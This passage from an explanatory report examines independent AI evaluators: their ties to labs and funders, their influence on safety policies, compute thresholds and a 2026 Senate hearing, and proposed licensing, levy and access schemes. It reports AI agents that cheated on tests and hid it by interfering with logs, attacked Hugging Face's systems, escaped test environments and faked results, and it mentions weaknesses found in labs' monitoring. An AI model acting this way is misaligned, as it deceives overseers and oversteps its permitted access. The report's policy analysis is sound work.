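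Bak-Coleman traces the staff and funding ties of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Page Hedley, who co-founded the member organisation Guidelight, had been a policy adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which helps fund METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities behind the evaluators, and asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement between oil companies and their inspectors.

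The comparison with oil investors funding pollution inspectors is fair as far as public trust is concerned, but less useful for predicting which way AI evaluators will lean. Oil investors would want the inspectors to find little pollution. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe would, if anything, be more willing to believe alarming results, while friendships with lab staff and the need for access would encourage evaluators to be lenient. These pressures may not cancel out. An evaluator might exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still be too lenient with the company that gives it access.

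METR's record includes findings that fit neither bias, such as its trial in which AI slowed developers down and its harsh May review of Anthropic's evidence. The ties are most likely to do harm where outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with the redacted parts of METR's November assessment. They matter less for Epoch's satellite estimates or METR's published data, because sceptics can redo much of that analysis themselves.

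## When outside measurements have changed policy

Outside measurements can influence policy to three degrees. The weakest is citation, when a government paper or a witness at a hearing mentions a result. The next is adoption, when a company or legislature uses a measurer's method or idea. The strongest is a changed decision, when someone delays a release, adds a safeguard or amends a bill because of a result. Citations are in print and easy to find. A claim that a result changed a decision needs better evidence, such as a statement by the person who made the decision, and at the very least the result must have come first.

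### Citations in reports and hearings

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the outside measurement that policymakers see most often. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science written for governments by a large group of experts. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a citation there means that the chart reached officials but is little evidence of what they did next.

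Citations of Stanford's AI Index are harder to interpret because the Index compiles other people's data. A ministry that takes a figure on training compute from the Index may be relying on Epoch AI's estimate, and its staff may never see Epoch's margin of error.

METR also lists five formal responses it made to US agencies between June 2023 and March 2025, on subjects from AI accountability to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Anyone can submit such responses, so the list is evidence of METR's effort more than of its influence.

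### Tying safeguards to measured capability

The best-documented case of adoption is an idea, the responsible scaling policy, which ARC Evals (now METR) described in a post on 26 September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards. If tests show that a model exceeds those capabilities, the developer must improve the safeguards or stop deploying and scaling up. For example, a company might promise much stronger protection against theft once a model can do most of an AI researcher's job. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter, who led METR's policy team and is now its president, gives setting such thresholds as a common answer to what dangerous-capability tests are for.

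When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its approach, even though Anthropic published the policy a week before ARC Evals' post. This is strong evidence that the idea came from ARC Evals, since companies seldom credit others for their own policies. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published safety policies had grown to eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

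METR also contributed to some of the later policies. In its comment on the AI Action Plan, METR told the White House it had advised many of the leading developers on such frameworks, and METR's staff profile *Chris Painter* credits Painter with helping to shape them. These are METR's own accounts, so they deserve less weight than Anthropic's acknowledgement.

Governments were also asking for safety policies. Britain requested them before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds. Some companies probably hoped that voluntary policies would prevent stricter laws. These pressures explain well why the companies published policies, but they don't explain as well why so many of the policies have the structure that ARC Evals proposed.

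That structure then entered law. Under the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models are expected to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and plan safeguards for them. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond when a model reaches one. Lawmakers could have taken this structure from the companies' policies without reading anything by METR, so METR's influence was probably indirect. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, but that doesn't show that it wrote any part of the code.

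SB 53 also left out the most demanding part of the original proposal. Companies choose their own thresholds, and the law does not require them to stop if a model crosses one before safeguards are ready. A company that sets a very high threshold can comply without changing its practices.

### Training-compute thresholds

Epoch AI's influence on the compute thresholds is much harder to establish. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and SB 53 uses that figure too.

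Some indirect evidence suggests that Epoch influenced the European compute threshold. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the European Commission said the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Neither company had published its model's training compute, so the Commission needed an outside estimate unless the companies had told it privately. Epoch kept the main public database, and its estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

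But the Commission could have got that number elsewhere. SemiAnalysis had published a similar one in July 2023, based on leaked details. Epoch's estimate was also too imprecise to settle whether GPT-4 was above the threshold, because it is only twice the threshold and its margin of error is a factor of 31.

In July 2025 the Commission also issued guidance on how companies should calculate training compute. It describes the same two methods that Epoch uses. Both were already standard in the field, so the Commission may not have taken them from Epoch. OpenAI researchers had popularised one of them, counting operations, in 2020.

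The evidence for an American link is weaker still. Biden's order gives no source for its compute threshold, which may have been a round figure above every model then known. Later legislators could copy the approach from one another. A Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

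Epoch's data are probably more useful for judging when a threshold is out of date. Epoch estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest run is 16 to 25 times bigger after two years, and a threshold that once covered one or two models will cover many.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

The Hugging Face attack led Congress to hear from outside measurers. On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Two of the five witnesses, Painter and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, led organisations that test models. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter described METR's findings. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, and those that cheated spent days trying to hide it, partly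 by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wanted policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the main request was for companies to tell the public more about their models' capabilities and about incidents. METR had already asked for more in July. It had collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, and to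 be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Other witnesses asked for stronger measures. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require embedded evaluations throughout a model's development. Apollo Research charges for evaluations, so it stands to gain from such a law. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted companies to be required to disclose incident logs and how they divide their computing power between research on control and other work. METR tried to check something similar at Anthropic later that autumn, but Anthropic dropped the check, so such a legal duty would give outsiders information they cannot now get by asking.

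The senators mostly accepted the findings. Their disagreement was about China, and no measurement of a model could have resolved it. The Republican Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters worried about a competitive disadvantage. The Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

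Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It might look as though Painter's evidence had led to the bill, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had announced it the day before. METR's written report of August could still have contributed. Other events that summer make even this uncertain:

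| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | After OpenAI discloses the attack, lawmakers propose a "kill switch" bill and another requiring independent security audits |
| 29 July | METR and OpenAI agree on an inquiry |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws cite reports of agents scheming to cheat tests |
| 29 September | Hawley announces the liability bill |
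| 30 September | Painter testifies |

Lawmakers proposed the July bills, described in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), before METR had examined anything at OpenAI, so the company's own disclosure must have been enough to prompt them. The September statement, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), may well draw on METR's findings about cheating. But OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR, and the sponsors were defending laws that had already passed.

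Lawmakers were also reacting to people inside the labs. Gold (2026) writes in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warnings had jolted some of them. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for 16 September with METR's Ajeya Cotra, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the campaigner Max Tegmark as speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. METR had real influence as one of several sources senators wanted to hear from, but nobody could separate its effect from that of the others.

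### Releases, safeguards and bills

There is little public evidence that outside measurements have changed decisions. No lab is clearly known to have delayed a release because of one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 as planned after Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Labs keep many of their dealings with evaluators confidential, so a short delay could have happened without outsiders learning of it.

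For safeguards, the best example is the test in which METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, some of which OpenAI says it has fixed. METR calls the vulnerabilities novel. If OpenAI didn't know about them, the test probably led to earlier fixes, although OpenAI already had strong reasons to improve its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. METR had already found several new weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in a similar three-week exercise, published in March 2026.

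Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an earlier but weaker example. The company added protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make such a weapon. SecureBio, an outside organization, had helped design one of the tests behind this judgement, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses. But Anthropic ran the test itself, alongside others, and presented the decision as a precaution. There is no evidence that the result of SecureBio's test was decisive.

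The largest decisions of 2026 seem to have had causes other than outside measurements. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra describes this as coming in the wake of that year's incidents, many of which the companies had discovered themselves or heard about from the victims.

SB 53 is probably the closest example of a bill changing because of an outside measurement. In July 2025 its sponsor, Scott Wiener, rewrote it to follow recommendations from an expert group that California's governor had convened. The group's report cited Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that developers disclosed too little, and the amended bill required more disclosure. But the index was one source among many, and one of its creators, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead writer of the report. The group might have recommended the same thing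 without the index.

### Measurements misread and set aside

Citing a measurement can do harm if people misunderstand the result. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing AI twice as quickly as the year before "despite" Dario Amodei's appeal for a slower pace. But METR measured growth from October 2025, and Amodei published the appeal on 12 September 2026, so nearly all the growth came before it. The finding is consistent with a company that accelerated, became alarmed and then asked for a slowdown, and also with one that never meant to slow down. Telling which is true would require measurements from after September.

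In a more careful explainer, foxphilip sensibly advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's chart instead of any single point. But foxphilip treats task length as a measure of complexity, which METR's scale does not establish, since a long task can be a series of simple steps. Misreading the chart can also lead people to underestimate AI as well as exaggerate it. The explainer extends the older trend to put week-long tasks in 2028, but models were already finishing such tasks on METR's newer suite in November 2026, so an official who planned around 2028 would probably have been too late.

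Governments may also accept advice or evidence without acting on it. In October 2024 METR commented on a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their advanced models, and suggested improvements to how it handled security and adversarial testing. The proposal depended on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked three months later. Better measurement would not have saved the proposal, because the new administration objected to the policy as a whole.

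In September 2026, after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, Curi found "mostly business as usual" inside the White House, which preferred that the industry police itself. An official argued that the companies had the most expertise and were free to slow down if they thought the situation was that dire. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

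The official is right that the companies know their models best, but that knowledge did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to rivals that don't. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI welcomed the companies' voluntary disclosures but objected that they rest only on goodwill. Senator Andy Kim likewise wanted to make sure that such commitments were "not just empty declarations".

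Ties between measurers and labs also weakened the case for relying on outsiders, as some White House officials considered the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that skeptics thought METR's ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors, and that people with Washington connections were thinking of founding their own evaluators. A conflict of interest can therefore reduce a measurer's influence even if it never biases a result.

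Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, pointed out that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outsiders such as METR. The power to compel evidence would remove the main weakness of METR's inquiry, which was that it took place at OpenAI's discretion.

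### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

Some critics think outside measurers have too much influence over which dangers governments notice. Kalkar and colleagues argue that current plans for verifying AI, including state laws on verification bodies, focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect harm from AI's ordinary use. That harm depends on the setting, since the same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another. Only the second use may need an independent check, and testing the model alone cannot show whether the screening is fair.

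SB 53 illustrates the concern. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a hiring system wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants, one at a time, the errors would fall outside that definition, however great the total harm. Olson reports a blunter version of the complaint from critics who think some safety research lacks substance and focuses too much on the end of the world.

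Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI in use, so they would benefit if governments paid for more of that work, just as METR benefits from concern about losing control of AI. Their remedy addresses both interests by having lawmakers decide which risks require an independent check, while evaluators only apply the criteria.

Groups that measure catastrophic risk can reply that other institutions already deal with many everyday harms. At the Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that state negligence and product-liability law, along with federal rules against unfair and deceptive practices, may already apply to AI. A rejected job applicant can at least try to sue, but people killed in a catastrophe can't, so testing beforehand matters more for catastrophic risks. Everyday and catastrophic risks are also less sharply divided than they were. METR's work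 on agents that evade control once seemed speculative to many people, but such agents have since broken into a real company's systems.

This is a good reason to measure catastrophic risk, but a weaker reason to measure little else. A job applicant who sues over a hiring system needs evidence, but usually can't find out how often the system makes mistakes. Outside measurers could supply that evidence.

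The measurers have probably not drawn political attention away from everyday harm either. At the hearing where Painter and Hobbhahn testified, Senator Ashley Moody spoke about fraud and harm to children. The bill by Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government assess incidents including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Outsiders had also produced evidence on everyday harms: AILuminate covers defamation, hate and bad medical advice, and HELM measured bias and toxicity. But METR had spent six days inside the company whose agents had just attacked another company, and benchmarks of biased answers gave senators no comparable story.

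## Laws and funding schemes meant to protect independence

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it in. Several American states have passed laws on outside checks of AI, and researchers have proposed ways to pay and protect evaluators to make them less dependent on the labs' goodwill. Many of these laws and proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check AI systems against stated criteria. A government can approve IVOs, require companies to undergo audits, or do both.

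### Licences and compulsory audits

California's two new AI auditing laws regulate evaluators more than the companies they examine. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September. One of them, SB 813, lets a state agency designate organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they can show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

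An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, included a state commission on AI standards. In August, legislators removed the commission and the state's duty to develop safety standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed these changes but still called the framework premature. The state will convene working groups to identify standards, but it might start approving organisations to check AI systems before those groups finish.

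From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone carrying out a "covered" audit in California to be registered. Such an audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so METR could probably go on testing public models unregistered. According to a summary on CalMatters, a registered auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit, and breaking the rules is grounds for removal from the register. Under such a rule, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have had to give up either the talks or the November assessment. An auditor could still start talks soon after the audit ends.

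Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which up to five IVOs will check AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies take part voluntarily, but those that pass can get "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to sign up, which SB 813 lacks. If they are free to choose their IVO, it could also encourage them to look for the most lenient one.

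Voluntary schemes may attract few customers. Even Fathom, which promotes IVOs, reports in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that industry demand for independent assurance is not yet strong enough.

Illinois avoids that problem by making audits compulsory. From 2028, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit covering catastrophic risks. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent", but Kalkar and colleagues find that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. Much will depend on whether the state accepts auditors paid by the labs.

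Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Commerce Department.

| Law or bill | Approval of evaluators | Duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Designation by a state agency | None |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration for covered audits | None |
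| Connecticut HB 5222 | Pilot with up to five IVOs | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | No licence | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Voluntary licence | None |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Federal licence | Assessment every six months |

Leading labs release models about two months apart on average, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite. A lab at that pace would release about six models between Illinois audits and three between federal assessments. An audit of a company's procedures would stay useful longer than a test of one model, but neither schedule could replace testing before release.

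### Replacing the client's fee with a levy

A compulsory audit can still be weak if the company picks and pays the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many highly rated securities turned out to be backed by risky mortgages.

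Their remedy is a compulsory pooled fund, which would work as follows:

1. A law obliges AI companies to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale.
2. A fund administrator, with neither companies nor evaluators on its governing body, invites bids for each assessment.
3. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. An independent committee chooses among the qualified bidders. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but cannot choose its own evaluator.
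4. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. It does not see the findings, and it pays no more for a good result or for a longer list of failures.

A separate arm of the same institution would license evaluators and review the quality of their work. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and responses to incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. IVOs could not sell advice to companies they evaluate, just as US law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. A consultancy such as Accenture would have to choose between evaluating a lab and advising it.

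The fund would remove evaluators' reason to please a particular lab but give them a new reason to please the committee, which might be their only large customer. If its members favoured one school of thought about AI risk, evaluators who disagreed could struggle to find work. Paying evaluators according to a plan could also discourage them from following unexpected leads. METR's team at OpenAI spent three times as long as it had expected because it noticed gaps in the first transcripts. Kalkar and colleagues would allow such changes if the evaluator justified them and the oversight body reviewed them, though a review could take longer than METR's whole inquiry.

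### Lessons from audit, air pollution and drug approval

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, is the closest precedent for collecting the money. Companies have to pay its levy, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. But the levy pays for supervising auditors, whom companies still choose and pay themselves. The board is therefore good evidence that a compulsory levy can work, but it doesn't show whether having an administrator assign the auditors would work.

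The levy also falls on thousands of companies, while there are only a handful of frontier labs. If six labs shared a $120 million fund equally and one refused to pay during a lawsuit, the fund would lose $20 million, or a sixth of its income. That risk is a strong reason for the advance payments and reserves that Kalkar and colleagues recommend.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. The institute has produced findings unwelcome to industry. In 2000, for example, its reanalysis broadly confirmed two disputed studies linking fine particles to early deaths. Joint funding works best when the sponsors want different things. It would protect AI evaluators less if the government and the labs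 both wanted reassuring results, perhaps because both feared falling behind China.

Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992. A company cannot choose a more lenient reviewer, and it pays whether or not the agency approves the drug. Critics still see a danger of capture, because the agency depends on the industry's money and regularly negotiates with it over performance goals, including review times. Pressure for speed can weaken a review even if nobody pays for a particular answer. Kalkar and colleagues present the fees as a model without discussing this criticism. An AI fund would run the same risk if labs could negotiate how long an evaluation may take.

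The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Unlike the pooled fund, it would rely on fees from companies that opt in. Industry would probably resist this less, but labs with the most to hide could stay out, as some companies already do with AILuminate. Voluntary funding can also leave an overseer dependent on the company it oversees. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

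At least one lab, Anthropic, might opt in. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework supports licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator.

### Access and arbitration

Funding alone would not give an evaluator access to a company's models. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access to models and information, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code also specifies when companies need an independent assessment. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice. The flexible wording allows expectations to rise as methods improve, but it also lets a company defend very limited access by pointing to rivals that give no more. Charnock and colleagues proposed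 their three access levels for this reason.

Labs have reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's words might be able to work out the model's size and design. Suggested safeguards include accounts that expire automatically, records of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms on the company's premises. These safeguards take staff time to set up, but METR's work on Anthropic's own hardware suggests a large lab can manage that.

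Kalkar and colleagues propose settling the remaining disputes through binding arbitration, partly modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. The evaluator would list the evidence it needs, and an oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would choose between the two. If the company still didn't provide the evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Under such a system, METR could have appealed when Anthropic dropped the check on how it divides its computing power.

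An arbitrator would need enough technical knowledge to judge what evidence is necessary, and would have to decide quickly. If a case took six weeks, a lab that releases a model every two months would be close to its next release. A right to information can also fail in practice. Michigan's state auditor requested data on an algorithm that the state's unemployment agency used. The agency relied on an outside developer for its data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which delayed later audits.

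### Testing without an invitation

Outsiders who test public models need a different kind of protection, because bypassing a chatbot's safeguards may break the company's terms of use. They could lose their accounts or be sued. Some providers prohibit benchmarking altogether, which is one reason AILuminate left out certain systems. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, suggests that healthy independent evaluation may require protecting researchers from liability while leaving auditors exposed to it. The risk of being sued would give auditors more reason to avoid careless reports.

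The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a congressional discussion draft of June 2026, would protect licensed independent verification organizations from lawsuits, except those over willful misconduct. This would help them publish findings a lab dislikes, but it would also protect them if they negligently approved a dangerous model. A narrower immunity, covering only lawsuits by the company being evaluated, would keep most of the benefit.

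For uninvited researchers, the usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testing from lawsuits and account bans. Good faith is hard to define because a criminal looking for help with a cyberattack may type the same prompts as a researcher. Conditions could include reporting dangerous findings privately first and not touching other people's data. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy may not cover tests for bias or bad medical advice, since these are not security flaws.

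### Rules for redaction

METR and SecureBio already disclose when missing material affects a conclusion, but only under their own contracts and policies. *Audit Cards* found in 2025 that most existing regulations and frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. A law could require every report to state what the company had removed, why, and which findings depended on it, so that the company could not negotiate to leave out the disclosure.

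Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator had examined, the overall result and its limits. Companies could dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators but could not suppress it, and unresolved disputes would stay on record.

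This would fix a serious weakness of the 2026 agreements by letting someone outside the company check whether a redaction was justified. The full findings from Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, for example, will go only to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation. But the public might learn less than it does now. METR's November report on Anthropic was heavily redacted but still contained much more information than such a statement would have to. The short statement should therefore be a minimum, and evaluators should be free to publish more. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much protection a company's secrets need.

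### Large firms and false assurance

Licensing can leave evaluation to large firms. If the paperwork, security checks and staff certificates cost $500,000 a year, they would take 10% of the income of an evaluator with $5 million, but 0.1% for a firm with $500 million. A university group might not apply. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this by scaling the requirements to an organisation's size, licensing specialists for particular kinds of work and giving grants to new entrants. These measures would help, though large firms could still spread the cost of bidding over many more contracts.

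A licence could also make poor work look officially approved. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Her organisation represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but evaluators share part of the worry. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence and safety-washing among the risks. There is good reason to take these risks seriously, since government approval of credit rating agencies did not make their ratings accurate.

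The danger is greatest when passing brings a legal benefit, as in Connecticut, before anyone has agreed on reliable tests. One safeguard is to limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system and require the evaluator to list what it could not test. Another is for the oversight body to inspect a random sample of evaluations and withdraw licences from evaluators whose work is repeatedly poor. A company could still advertise that it had passed under either safeguard.

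### Government testers and the White House

Critics of private evaluators often want the government to do the testing itself, as it does with car crash tests. A public body does not have to compete for clients, and a law could give it the power to demand evidence. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* recommends building this capacity as a backstop to independent auditors. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a stronger federal testing centre with guaranteed minimum funding and emergency access to models. The proposal would also exempt sensitive commercial information from public-records requests, which might make the centre's work harder for outsiders to check.

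The existing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is small and unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR raised seven times the centre's annual budget in commitments in six months. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

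Two former officials say the White House has also recently had the centre's staff report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to two presidential advisers. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and an evaluator with more influence but less freedom to publish would be of little use to the public.

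The government's own testing already has a secrecy problem. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the administration had a confidential framework for evaluating frontier models before release. The administration handed over 132 pages of records only after Protect Democracy requested them and sued.

These reports are also a problem for the plans to license private evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act would put licensing under the Commerce Department, and the June draft would give most of that work to the testing centre itself. An administration that wanted lenient audits could then approve lenient auditors, even if no lab paid them directly. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but the clearinghouse it proposes would also be a federal body.

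Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could be private, like the nonprofit ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. A president would find such a body harder to redirect. But it would still need a law to make the labs pay and cooperate, and a later Congress could repeal that law.
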